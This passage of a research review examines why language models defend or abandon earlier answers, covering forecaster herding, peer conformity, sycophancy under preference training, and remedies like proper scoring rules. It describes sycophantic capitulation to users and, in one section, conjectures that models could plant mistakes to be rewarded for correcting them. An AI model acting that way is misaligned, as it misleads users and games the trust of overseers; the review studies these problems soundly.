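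Following the analysts made almost no difference to the models' accuracy. Hu and Zhao judged the ratings by later share returns, and the analysts were right 33% of the time. GPT-5 was right 33.0% of the time with the analyst's rating and 33.6% without it. Always answering "neutral" would have been more accurate than any of them, since 40% of the shares counted as neutral. Herding requires a forecaster to neglect useful information of their own, and the models showed little sign of having any. However, they gave one unsupported sentence more weight than the several pages that contradicted it, which would be a serious fault in a task where the pages were informative.

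### Market prices

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 models on events from Kalshi, an exchange where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. The models received recent news and the contract price, which serves as the market's probability. Across 1,367 events, GPT-5's forecasts had an average squared error of 0.184, compared with 0.187 for the market, a negligible difference. Several leading models did better than the market when the outcome was still far off, but the market overtook them as the outcome approached because traders absorbed late news faster.

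In a smaller set of 100 events, models with access to market prices were more accurate on average than models without them, so it was sensible to give weight to the market. Their forecasts generally followed the price but were more cautious. Llama 4 Scout's were especially cautious when prices implied that an outcome was almost certain.

Yang and colleagues show this only for contracts that paid out, where a cautious forecast and a generally low one look the same. Contracts that didn't pay out would distinguish the two, since a cautious model should give these a higher probability than the market does. Also, when the price is near 100%, a model can hardly differ from it except by being lower. Some caution may have been justified, since across the full set of events, the probabilities from the five models that Yang and colleagues highlight matched actual frequencies better than the market's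 did.

A model can also differ from the market without any wish to stand out, because it misremembers the past. In *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026), confident but wrong recall was the main source of disagreement between models and markets. Models that identified what they couldn't recall did better.

Agreement between models can mislead in the same way. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) compared four models' estimates of economic figures with the consensus of professional forecasters just before each release. The models missed turning points together, and they all did badly on inflation. The professionals were hard to beat on inflation because they were off by at most 0.1 percentage points in four of five monthly consumer price releases. The models' shared mistakes resemble Bikhchandani and Sharma's "spurious herding", in which people act alike because they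 have the same information.

### Other models' answers

In *Conformity in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) adapted psychological experiments on conformity and found that every model they tested moved toward the majority answer to some degree, whether its first answer was right or wrong. The models conformed more when they were less certain, as a careful reasoner would. Instruction-tuned models conformed less.

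Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, asked whether seeing other models' answers does a model more good than harm. They gave four models 2,500 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered, saw its own answer and those of six invented peers, who gave no reasons, and answered again. In the mixed condition, three peers chose the right answer and the other three chose different wrong ones. In the other conditions, all six chose the right answer or all six chose the same wrong one.

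| | Right answers lost: mixed peers | Right answers lost: all peers wrong | Wrong answers corrected: mixed peers | Wrong answers corrected: all peers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1% | 95.5% | 55.6% | 98.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 51.7% | 61.3% | 24.4% | 39.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 10.5% | 18.4% | 3.2% | 5.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.8% | 79.6% | 44.0% | 59.0% |
| All four | 15.6% | 62.9% | 32.7% | 51.5% |

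Qu and colleagues conclude that models are much easier to mislead than to correct. Peers who gave wrong answers raised the share of right answers lost by 47 percentage points, while peers who gave right answers raised the share of wrong answers corrected by only 19 points.

The comparison exaggerates the difference because the mixed peers already favored the right answer by three votes to one. Six right peers increase that lead from two votes to six, while six wrong peers turn it into a six-vote lead for a wrong answer, a change twice as large. With unanimous groups alone, the models gave up 63% of their right answers and corrected 52% of their wrong ones. Three of the four models still show the gap, but Qwen2.5-7B followed the group in both cases. Qu and colleagues also point out that the questions a model first got wrong were probably harder.

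Whether the models should have followed a unanimous group depends on how independent its members are. Suppose a model is 80% confident in one of four options, and each peer is right 60% of the time, with mistakes spread evenly over the other options. If six independent peers all choose the same other option, Bayes' rule gives that option a probability of over 99%. If the six are copies of one system and always make the same mistakes, their votes count as one, and the model's confidence in its own answer should fall only to 65%. Nothing in the prompt indicated whether the peers were independent. Developers who build systems from several similar models do have this information, and they have good reason to be suspicious of agreement among those models.

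### Running the overshoot test on a model

No published study seems to apply the overshoot test, in which a score above one half suggests anti-herding, to a language model's forecasts. Wang and colleagues have the data for it, since they recorded each model's forecast, the analysts' average and the reported earnings.

The test makes sense only if the model has seen the consensus. In the earlier example, where private signals are as precise as the consensus, a forecaster who honestly reports their signal without having seen the consensus would score 0.75. Their lack of information would look like extreme anti-herding. Researchers can put the consensus in a model's prompt, but they often have to guess which consensus human forecasters had seen. That guess can change the result, as it did for exchange rates.

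Yes/no events need a different calculation, because a 70% forecast is always too low if the event happens and too high if it doesn't. Researchers can instead compare groups of forecasts. Suppose a model forecasts 70% for each of 100 events that the market puts at 60%. If 65 happen, the model's forecasts were twice as far from the market's as they should have been, and if 75 happen, they weren't far enough. By this measure, a model that forecasts 85% when the market correctly forecasts 95% is also anti-herding, even though its forecast is more cautious than the market's.

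Noise could produce a high score, as it can for people, but it is easier to deal with in a model. A researcher can ask for the same forecast many times, with slight changes in wording, and test the average. If the score falls to one half, noise was responsible. Averaging would not remove false memories, so the researcher should also ask the model about similar past events and check whether the score is high only where the model's recall is wrong.

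## Whether approval training works like a concern for reputation

The comparison between approval training and a forecaster's concern for reputation rests on four premises:

1. The people or systems that judge a model's answers often can't check whether they are true.
2. They can see the model's earlier answer when they judge a later one.
3. They take consistency as a sign of competence.
4. Training turns this preference into behavior that continues when nobody is judging.

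If all of these held, models might repeat their earlier answers for much the same reason as the students who counted letters for an employer. The middle of the argument is the weakest part, because in the training data that outsiders can inspect, judges seldom see an earlier answer being challenged, and they seem to reward agreement with the user rather than consistency.

### Whether judges can check the answer

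A rater who knows the right answer doesn't need to look for signs of competence. Many raters don't know it, but their choices still depend partly on what is true. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) studied three sets of human preferences, using a language model to grade how far each reply endorsed the user's claims and whether those claims were valid. For each kind of claim, they took the share of comparisons in which raters preferred the more agreeable reply and subtracted the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

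In HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic, this margin was 14.5 percentage points for valid factual claims and only 3.4 for invalid moral ones. In votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where the public compares models, it was 14.2 points for valid factual claims and 23.4 for invalid moral ones. Raters on the website were most drawn to agreement on invalid moral claims, where they should have resisted it.

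Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, point out that if a program that checks answers favors agreement, someone has specified the check wrongly. When people judge the answers instead, a reward for agreement may simply reflect what they like.

But training on checkable answers doesn't necessarily make a model less agreeable. A program that checks sums, for example, doesn't penalize a model for echoing a user's politics. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models after each stage of training. One, OLMo 3 7B, agreed with users' stated opinions 2.2 points more often after preference training, and a further 11.7 points more often after the next stage, which rewarded verifiably correct answers.

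### Whether judges see the earlier answer

A rater can reward consistency only in a conversation that already contains an answer. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* looks for such conversations in the preference data for OLMo 3 7B, a set of about 260,000 pairs of replies. Only 4% of the pairs come from conversations with more than one turn. An automatic search found 11 pairs in which the user corrects a fact, and in those, both replies do what the user asks, so choosing between them can't teach a model whether to stand by an answer.

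Few or no human raters judged the replies in this dataset, so training on it is approval training only in a loose sense. For almost half of the pairs, the developers treated the reply from a large model, Qwen3-32B, as better than the reply from a small one, Qwen3-0.6B. For most of the rest, GPT-4.1 chose the better reply. The developers then trained the model on the pairs with *direct preference optimization*, which doesn't use a separate reward model.

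Commercial developers may use far more conversations in which users object. Yang and colleagues note that outsiders can't see the details of the leading models' training methods.

### What raters and reward models prefer

The idea that raters teach models to be agreeable goes back to Sharma and colleagues (2023). According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), Sharma's team analyzed Anthropic's preference data and found that raters were more likely to prefer replies that matched the user's beliefs. Training a model to score well with a preference model sometimes made it sacrifice truthfulness for agreement. Yang and colleagues add that Sharma's team also found that both people and preference models often favored well-written sycophantic replies.

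Bhattacharjee and colleagues found the same tendency, but it was weak:

| Dataset | Preferred reply was more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Margin, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

When the two replies differed in agreeableness, the more agreeable one won about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in Community Alignment, which used raters from five countries. Much of this preference was reasonable, because users are often right.

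These figures concern agreement with a user's claims. They don't show whether raters prefer a model that stands by its earlier answer or one that abandons it, and no published analysis seems to compare such replies when they are of equal quality. So there is little direct evidence that raters see consistency as a sign of competence, as the employers did in Falk and Zimmermann's experiment.

Raters might also like an apology, but a model can apologize without changing its answer. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, about a third of replies to a challenge contained an explicit apology. Of these, 58.7% kept the original claim, compared with 68.1% of the replies without an apology. Rewarding apologies would therefore push a model only slightly toward changing its answers. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) compares users' preferences among three kinds of chatbot apology (rote, explanatory and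 empathic), but it can't show whether they would have preferred a firm answer.

Automated judges can reward agreement even when their instructions don't mention it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. For social harmony, the instructions told judges to reward replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong." They then trained copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with judges that followed instructions like these, and other copies with judges that favored the opposite values.

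The copies trained for the original values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases, compared with 36.9% for the other copies. Their rate was higher for all 20 values, but the researchers had picked these values because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. With 20 values picked at random, the rate was higher for some values and lower for others.

A model that judges its own work may come closer to rewarding persistence. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that models rate their earlier outputs less favorably when the prompt attributes them to another model. A model used to judge conversations containing its own answers might therefore be too lenient toward replies that defend them. The study didn't test whether training with such a judge makes a model more persistent.

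### When the judge is also the challenger

A user who objects to an answer already thinks it is wrong, whereas a forecaster's client usually has no strong opinion about the forecast. If that user then rates the model's reply, they may rate it higher for giving way, even if they are sincerely trying to judge the model's competence.

Suppose half of all models are skilled. After an objection, a skilled model keeps 95% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones, while an unskilled model keeps half of its answers whether they are right or wrong. By Bayes' rule, the judge should put the chance that the model is skilled at:

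| Judge's confidence in the first answer | Model keeps it | Model changes it |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.62 | 0.29 |
| 20% | 0.41 | 0.57 |

The client, who trusts the first answer, takes consistency as a sign of skill, while the challenger, who doubts it, takes a change of mind as the better sign. With these numbers, the two signs are equally good when the judge thinks the first answer has a 40% chance of being right. The two judges interpret the same behavior differently because they started with different beliefs about the answer, and neither is vain or wants flattery.

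A rater who wants to feel respected would favor giving way even more. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a stronger preference for validating replies when the user seemed less open to disagreement. The preference was also stronger in HH-RLHF, where raters played the user, and in Chatbot Arena, where raters were real users, than in Community Alignment. But the datasets differ in many other ways, including the claims users made.

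The same training could therefore teach a model to defend its earlier answers or to abandon them, depending on who judges it. An outside rater who trusts the model might reward it for holding firm, while a user who has just objected might reward it for giving way. The comparison with forecasters depends on the judge being a trusting outsider, but chatbots are often judged by the user who objected.

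### From a weak preference to a strong habit

A slight preference among raters can have a large effect on a model. In Shapira and colleagues' theory, training multiplies the starting probability of each reply by

e^(β*r*)

and then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Here *r* is the reply's reward, and β measures how hard the training pushes toward high rewards.

Suppose that in 59% of comparisons, raters prefer the reply that gives way, which is how often they preferred the more agreeable reply in HH-RLHF. A reward model fitted to these choices scores such replies about 0.35 higher. If the model starts by giving way in 20% of cases, training raises that share to 26% when β is 1 and to 59% when β is 5. If it starts at 1%, the share reaches only 5.5% even when β is 5. In this theory, training amplifies what the model already does and can't produce a reply that had no chance of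 appearing.

The calculation assumes that all replies that give way have the same advantage. In practice, a few such replies with very high rewards can dominate as β grows, even if replies that hold firm score better on average.

The evidence from real training is mixed. The next table shows how often models changed right answers to wrong ones when challenged. The first three rows come from Yang and colleagues, whose challenges escalated from a simple objection to arguments with citations. The last row comes from *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, by Blank and colleagues, whose challenges named no alternative answer.

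| Model | Base model | After instruction tuning | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| OLMo 3 7B, no alternative named | not tested | 12% | 32% |

Preference training made two of the three models less likely to give up right answers. Across all of Yang and colleagues' tests, which also covered opinions and personal advice, it increased sycophancy in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. They conclude that preference training is probably not the main cause of sycophancy. However, companies often use their own models to write examples for instruction tuning. Those models may already have been through approval training, so the tendency could have come indirectly from raters.

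Despite their high figures, base models don't give way to every objection. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, used a bare objection, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right," and read the model's next answer directly from its probabilities. The three base models they could test mostly kept their right answers. Later versions gave up more of them, and the increase began with instruction tuning. In Tülu 3, preference training then lowered the rate, as in the table.

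Yao and colleagues also tried the sentence "I think the answer is X," where X was wrong. The trained models followed it on 12% to 52% of the questions they could answer correctly when it came before the question, and on 61% to 100% when it came after they had answered. The models were therefore easier to sway once they had given an answer, whereas training that taught them to protect a record of consistency would have made them harder to sway.

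In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) tested 741 versions of 30 open models, saved at different points in training. They presented a verdict on a moral question as the model's own earlier answer, then had the user object. In most cases, the models already gave way before instruction tuning or preference training. A user's opposing opinion made OLMo 3 7B 24 percentage points more likely to change its verdict at the end of the first stage of pretraining, and 59 points more likely soon after the developers added data containing instructions. Later training increased this effect in some models and reduced it in others, typically by about 11 points.

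Huang and Cai's results seem to conflict with Yao and colleagues' finding that base models mostly keep their answers when challenged. The difference may arise because Yao and colleagues challenged correct answers that the models had chosen themselves. A model may be less likely to defend a verdict that someone else inserted, especially on a question with no agreed answer.

Later training has more effect on which questions a model gives in to pressure on than on how often it gives in overall. For Tülu 3 8B, Huang and Cai first predicted which questions these would be from how the model behaved without pressure. Adding the pattern from the model's own preference-training stage removed 85% of the remaining error, while the pattern from another model with the same base removed only 19%. So training can have a lasting effect on where a model gives in, even when it doesn't make the model more or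 less compliant overall.

### A habit that nobody chose to reward

A model can learn to give way even when judges don't prefer it, as OLMo 3 7B did. The share of right answers it gave up rose from 12% to 32% during preference training, although almost none of the data involved a challenge. Blank and colleagues also found that the preferred replies weren't more agreeable in general. When only one of two replies endorsed a user's false premise, that reply was preferred 10.6% of the time.

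The cause seems to be the models that wrote the replies. Qwen3-32B, which wrote many of the preferred replies, gave in to challenges 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B, which wrote the rejected ones. When Blank and colleagues trained OLMo only on pairs from these two models, it gave up 35% of its right answers. When they swapped the labels so that the small model's replies were preferred, the figure fell to 0.6%. Across 15 pairs of models, the ratio between the two models' rates of giving in explained about three quarters of the variation in how often the trained model gave in.

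No small group of examples caused the behavior. Removing the 60,000 pairs that seemed most closely linked to it didn't reduce it. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) then tried another way of choosing pairs, and removing 30,000 made only a slight difference.

In reputational models, a forecaster learns what impresses the evaluator and acts on it. Here, the training data favored the better model's replies for other reasons, and the model being trained picked up the tendency to give way from those replies. Someone who found this tendency in the finished model could easily conclude that raters had rewarded it.

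### What a model lacks that a forecaster has

A forecaster's next job may depend on what people think of the last forecast, whereas a model has no career that one answer could advance or damage. Users and developers choose between models, but the model gets no benefit from being chosen.

Models also usually start a new conversation with no memory of earlier ones, so they have no record to protect. Some assistants store information about the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching profile of the user directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement in all 14 models they tested, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. But the profile didn't include the model's past answers, so the increase can't be explained by the model defending them.

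The rewards also differ. A forecaster builds a reputation over many forecasts, and a mistake can still matter years later. In approval training, judges usually score one reply at a time, and a good reply doesn't earn the model credit that it could lose later.

A model could still have a habit that looks like a concern for reputation. If raters had rewarded consistency often enough, the model could be consistent without caring what anyone thought of it, just as a person who learned as a child to apologize may keep doing it when nobody is offended, and without expecting anything in return. Even in people, the behavior doesn't prove the motive, and Ehrbeck and Waldmann rejected their own strategic explanation of forecasters' biases.

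A forecaster motivated by reputation should become less consistent when the forecasts are anonymous, but a habit should continue whether or not anyone is judging, unless training also taught the model to recognize when it is being judged. Self-signalling, in which people judge their own ability by their consistency, would also continue without an audience, but it requires a memory of past choices, which most models have only within a conversation.

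### Training on first-person reactions

An October 2026 experiment shows how easily training can change how a model responds to a challenge, even when the examples aren't about defending an answer to a factual question. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on short reactions to everyday events such as a late bus. A language model wrote roughly 343 reactions reflecting each of six beliefs about oneself: being incapable or capable, unlovable or lovable, and worthless or worthy.

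The researchers then told the trained models that they disagreed with the models' answers. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often models with a negative belief changed their answers than models with the opposite belief. Llama-3.1-8B has three figures because the researchers repeated its training with different random seeds.

| Pair of beliefs | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
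|---|---|---|---|
| Incapable or capable | +37.3, +11.3, +47.1 | 0.0 | −0.2 |
| Unlovable or lovable | +29.3, +36.8, +26.7 | 0.0 | +0.1 |
| Worthless or worthy | +19.3, +21.1, +22.9 | +1.0 | +1.2 |

The effect on Llama was large, but it wasn't specific to beliefs about competence, and the other two models hardly changed. Since the table compares negative beliefs with positive ones, it doesn't show whether the negative training made Llama give way more or whether the positive training made it hold firmer.

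Another result was more consistent, appearing in all three models. After being told that their answers to mathematics problems were wrong, versions trained on the belief that they were incapable were 9 to 14 percentage points more likely to stop trying than versions trained on the belief that they were capable. The "incapable" versions also picked "I don't know" 2.7 to 5.6 times as often on factual questions that both versions got right when they had to choose an answer.

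Wu and colleagues use "belief" to mean a pattern of responses and make no claim about experience. Nobody had rewarded these models for backing down, yet they did, which fits the idea that a habit needs no motive. Llama may have learned to play an insecure character, and such characters tend to back down. Developers who train a model to sound humble or confident could likewise change how it responds to challenges without intending to.

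### Telling the explanations apart

Approval training is one of at least four possible explanations for how models treat their earlier answers. Models might also be continuing a text coherently, sensibly trusting earlier work, or deferring to the user. The table shows what each explanation predicts in three situations, with the state of the evidence in brackets. The last column covers the case where judges see only the second reply during training, not the answer before it.

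| Explanation | First answer attributed to another model | Base model | Judges can't see the first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval training rewards consistency | Less persistence (evidence agrees) | Little or no persistence (indirect evidence against) | No habit of consistency forms (untested) |
| Coherent continuation of text | Less persistence (evidence agrees) | Persistence (indirect evidence agrees) | Persistence remains (untested) |
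| Reasonable trust in earlier work | Equal trust if the other model is equally reliable (evidence against, but with a flaw) | Trust depends on how reliable the earlier answer seems (untested) | Trust remains (untested) |
| Deference to the user | Gives way whoever wrote the answer (untested) | Gives way only if it learned this from ordinary text (evidence mixed) | Gives way if it learned this elsewhere (nearest evidence agrees) |

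Most of the evidence comes from tests that attribute the model's answer to another model. When Kumaran and colleagues did this, the bias they had found disappeared, which fits both approval training and coherent continuation. This result counts against reasonable trust, but less than it seems to, because their prompt also warned that the other model's accuracy was unknown. Deference to the user can't explain why the models Wang and Koch tested often adopted a position more readily when the prompt called it the model's own than when it called it the user's.

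*Who Flips?* complicates the picture, because its results fit trust in earlier work better than a learned habit of standing by the last answer.

Armstrong found that base models' answers to one question carried over to their answers to a different question. This is the nearest evidence on whether base models persist in an earlier answer to the same question. Nobody seems to have used base models to repeat Kumaran and colleagues' comparison of visible and hidden answers. Yao and colleagues found that base models already moved toward a claim in the prompt, and moved further when it came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger, but mostly didn't give way to a bare objection.

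The last column has almost no evidence. The closest comes from OLMo 3 7B, which learned to give way even though its judges almost never saw a challenged answer. That counts against the idea that models capitulate only because judges reward it, but it isn't evidence about persistence. A direct test would be to train two copies of a model on the same conversations, showing the first answer to one copy's judges and hiding it from the other's. If approval works like reputation, only the copy whose judges saw the first answer should become more consistent.

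### A conjecture about planted mistakes

If judges like to see a model correct itself, the model might learn to make mistakes on purpose so that it can fix them later. This is a conjecture, and no published experiment seems to have shown it.

Ordinary approval training gives a model no incentive to plant a mistake and correct it later. Suppose a right reply scores 1, a mistake scores 0 and a correction scores *c*. If judges score each reply separately, a planted mistake loses a point, because the later correction doesn't add to that reply's score. If the training adds up the scores for a two-reply conversation, planting a mistake and correcting it scores *c* in total, while being right twice scores 2. Planting the mistake then scores higher only if judges value one correction more than two right replies.

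Planting a mistake to correct later becomes more plausible if judges score only the end of a conversation and the training credits that score to every reply in it. Planting a mistake then raises the score whenever *c* is above 1, meaning that judges prefer a correction to an answer that was right all along. An evaluator like the one in Li's model wouldn't have this preference, because in that model an expert who was right twice always looks better than one who changed to the right answer.

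Repeated rounds of training might have a similar effect even if judges score each reply separately. Suppose developers let a model write conversations, keep the replies that judges like and train the next version on them. A model that tended to make small mistakes and then eagerly correct them would lose points at first. But the next round's conversations would contain more of those mistakes, giving it more chances to earn points by correcting them.

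The tendency would spread only if these gains outweighed the harm from the mistakes. The model would also have to correct mistakes better than a version that didn't plant them, and it isn't clear why it would, since a careful model can also fix errors it finds in a conversation. If the model did plant mistakes, suspiciously easy ones should appear early in conversations, and there should be fewer of them when it has only one chance to answer.

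## Training and design remedies

A good remedy would make a model change its answer when the evidence warrants it, and change its confidence by as much as the evidence warrants. Rewarding a model just for holding firm, or just for accepting correction, won't do this, because neither reward depends on whether the answer was right. For example, suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right and is then challenged on every one. The last two columns show the results if training pushes one tendency to its limit, assuming that challengers name the right answer whenever the model is wrong.

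| Outcome | Before training | Rewarded only for keeping answers | Rewarded only for changing them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer kept | 49 | 70 | 0 |
| Right answer dropped | 21 | 0 | 70 |
| Wrong answer corrected | 15 | 0 | 30 |
| Wrong answer kept | 15 | 30 | 0 |
| Right at the end | 64 | 70 | 30 |

Rewarding steadfastness makes the model keep the 21 right answers that it used to drop, but also 15 mistakes that it used to correct. Rewarding openness does the opposite. Rewarding steadfastness raises accuracy by six points here, so a developer who looked only at accuracy might think the model had learned better judgment.

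### What the evaluator sees

In the reputational theories, experts distort a second report because the evaluator can compare it with the first. An obvious remedy is to ask only once, after the expert has all the evidence. Li compares this with asking for a report after each clue. An expert who reports only once has no reason to look consistent and so passes on the second, better clue. But the evaluator never learns the first clue, which also contained some information.

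Suppose half of all experts are able and half are mediocre. An able expert's first clue is right 70% of the time and the second 95%, while a mediocre expert's clues are right 50% and 70% of the time. In Li's model, both kinds of expert report honestly if their pay rises in proportion to their reputation. A single favorable report, made after the second clue, then leaves a company's owner 82.5% sure that an investment will succeed. Two favorable reports raise this to 86%, while an unfavorable report followed by a favorable one gives 77%. An owner who needs to be 85% sure could therefore invest after two favorable reports, but never after a single report.

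Asking for two reports is worse than asking for one when it causes too much distortion. In Li's example where one expert in a thousand is able, final reports were right about 70% of the time, while a single report would have been right 90%. Li concludes that a single report is better when able experts are extremely rare, or when everyone would repeat their first report. Two reports are better when experts would report both clues honestly, and can be better when the decision requires very precise information.

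The evaluator learns the first clue only if the expert has to commit to it before seeing the second. If the evaluator asks for both reports at the end, and able experts improve faster, everyone reports the second clue twice, which looks both consistent and accurate. A developer who wants to know what a model first thought should therefore record its answer at the time, rather than ask for both its original and final views afterwards.

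The developer can store the first answer and show the grader only the final reply and the evidence. The grader then can't reward consistency with the first answer, but the developer can still measure the revision. Li cites Prat's (2005) result that an evaluator may do better to see whether a report was right without seeing what the expert reported. A program that returns only "right" or "wrong" comes close to this. But Li warns that asking for a single report may fail if experts can volunteer their early views informally. A model's final reply could similarly reveal its first answer, for example by opening with an apology for it.

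Hiding a model's first answer from the grader helps only if graders reward consistency, and there is little evidence that they do. It is also different from hiding the answer from the model itself. In Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, hiding the first answer from Gemma 3 12B removed the model's excess confidence when nobody disagreed, but made it much too easily swayed when an adviser disagreed.

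### Rewarding honest probabilities

Most training on checkable answers gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. As *SanSi* (2026) points out, this reward is highest when the model puts all its probability on one option, so it trains the answer and not the confidence. Proper scoring rules, under which forecasters gain nothing by misreporting, train the stated probability as well. The best known is the Brier score,

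(*p* − *y*)²,

where *p* is the forecast and *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance expects these scores:

| Stated probability | If it happens | If it doesn't | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

The scoring rule does not depend on earlier forecasts. If news lowers the forecaster's honest estimate from 70% to 55%, repeating 70% raises the expected penalty by 0.0225, the square of the 15-point gap. Moving only to 60% raises it by 0.0025. The penalty for small distortions is therefore so small that even a weak reward for consistency elsewhere in training could outweigh it.

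A developer can add the Brier score to an ordinary reward for correct answers, so that a model gets 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared error in its stated confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) shows that the model still gets the highest expected reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right. If its stated confidence *p* is honest, the expected reward is *p*². The logarithmic score is also a proper scoring rule, but it doesn't guarantee this. Combined with the same reward, it gives an expected −0.19 for an answer with an even chance of being right and 0 for one that is certainly wrong and given with zero confidence. A model could therefore do better by giving such an answer than by giving its best guess.

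Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 yes/no questions about the news. The model saw only articles from before the forecast date, and its reward depended on what happened later. The researchers left out two common parts of the training procedure that would have interfered with the incentive to be honest, one of which was a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

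On 965 new questions, training with the Brier score improved the model's Brier score from 0.186 to 0.165. Always forecasting 28.5%, the share of events that happened, would score 0.204. The model's calibration error, the average gap between its probabilities and how often the events happened, fell from 0.110 to 0.057. Training with the logarithmic score reduced it to 0.043. A third rule, which concentrates on errors near 50%, reduced it only to 0.095, although all three give the same incentive in theory. The main comparison used one training run for each rule, so some of these differences could be luck.

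The model made its forecasts for each question from a single set of articles, so the experiment can't show whether it would revise a forecast correctly when more news arrived. A developer could train this skill by having the model forecast before and after the news, then scoring each forecast separately against the outcome. If both forecasts are honest and make full use of the information available at the time, the revisions won't predict the errors in the later forecasts. Gao and colleagues came close to this by fine-tuning on the mathematically best forecasts for a random series, but no such forecasts are available for real news.

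Many questions also have no outcome to score against. Turtel and colleagues dropped questions that they couldn't settle clearly, and the ones they kept all closed within 90 days. Moral questions, most personal advice and forecasts for the distant future don't fit this method. Scoring against a rater's verdict instead of the outcome rewards the model for predicting what raters will accept. If a claim has a 30% chance of being true but 80% of raters would accept it, the forecast with the best expected score is 80%.

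### Examples of good and bad persuasion

Another approach trains the model on conversations in which it should sometimes hold firm and sometimes give way. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, had two small models debate trivia questions. At each turn, a model wrote several replies in different roles, such as a persuader who appeals to emotion or a listener who resists, and each reply started a new branch of the debate. A reply scored a point if its answer was right, plus a point for every right answer later in its branch. The researchers then trained models to prefer the higher-scoring of two replies to the same message.

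One study compared training on examples of resisting bad persuasion, examples of accepting good persuasion, and an equal mix of both. In the test, half of the debates pushed a model away from a right answer and half pushed it toward one.

| Share handled correctly | Mistral-7B: resists a wrong answer | Mistral-7B: accepts a right answer | Llama-3.1-70B: resists a wrong answer | Llama-3.1-70B: accepts a right answer |
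|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 25.3% | 65.6% | 54.5% | 61.5% |
| Trained only to resist | 64.7% | 22.4% | 50.7% | 13.7% |
| Trained only to accept | 20.9% | 62.6% | 41.7% | 66.2% |
| Trained on both | 53.0% | 59.2% | 80.4% | 68.7% |

As the first table would suggest, training Mistral only to resist made it keep more right answers but accept far fewer corrections, and its overall accuracy fell slightly, from 45.4% to 43.6%. Training it on the mix raised accuracy to 56.1%. The larger Llama model improved on both halves of the test with the mix, but training it only to resist didn't make it better at resisting. In some of those training runs, the model had started refusing to answer.

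Measuring only lost accuracy would hide how poorly the Llama version trained only to resist performed from the start. When a user asked if it was sure, its accuracy fell just 0.4 points, but it had started at 43.9%. The untrained model fell from 73.1% to 40.1%, while the version trained on both went from 73.2% to 73.4%.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also looked at how a smaller Llama model, after the balanced training, decided when to switch answers. The probabilities the model gave to its own answer and to the alternative predicted its choice 96% of the time. How confident the other speaker sounded made no significant difference. This is sensible when the other speaker is no more reliable than the model, but under Bayes' rule the model should also consider how reliable its source is. A model that judged only by plausibility would reject a surprising correction from a real expert.

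The questions all had short, checkable answers, and most were trivia. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues warn that resistance to persuasion could also make a model harder to control.

In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to professional knowledge and safety. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B gave up 97% of its right answers and corrected 99% of its wrong ones after three rounds of persuasion on the knowledge questions. The researchers trained it on replies, written by GPT-4o mini, that refuted misleading arguments and accepted good ones. On the safety questions, its accuracy under misleading persuasion rose from 4.2% to 76.5%. They report that this training also made the model more receptive to corrections, while a cautionary prompt or training it only to resist persuasion did not. However, the training and test arguments used the same persuasion techniques,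 so the model might do less well against unfamiliar ones.

One-sided training examples remain common. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) trains a model to answer a question the same way whether or not the user has stated a preferred answer. The user's preferred answer in the training pairs is always wrong, so none of the examples include a user opinion worth considering.

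### Learning to correct mistakes

Training a model to correct its own mistakes is difficult because the easiest way to end with a right answer is to get it right the first time and then change nothing. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind ran into this problem in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*. They had Gemini 1.5 Flash solve mathematics problems, told it that its solution might contain an error, and asked it to try again. The last two columns give shares of all the problems.

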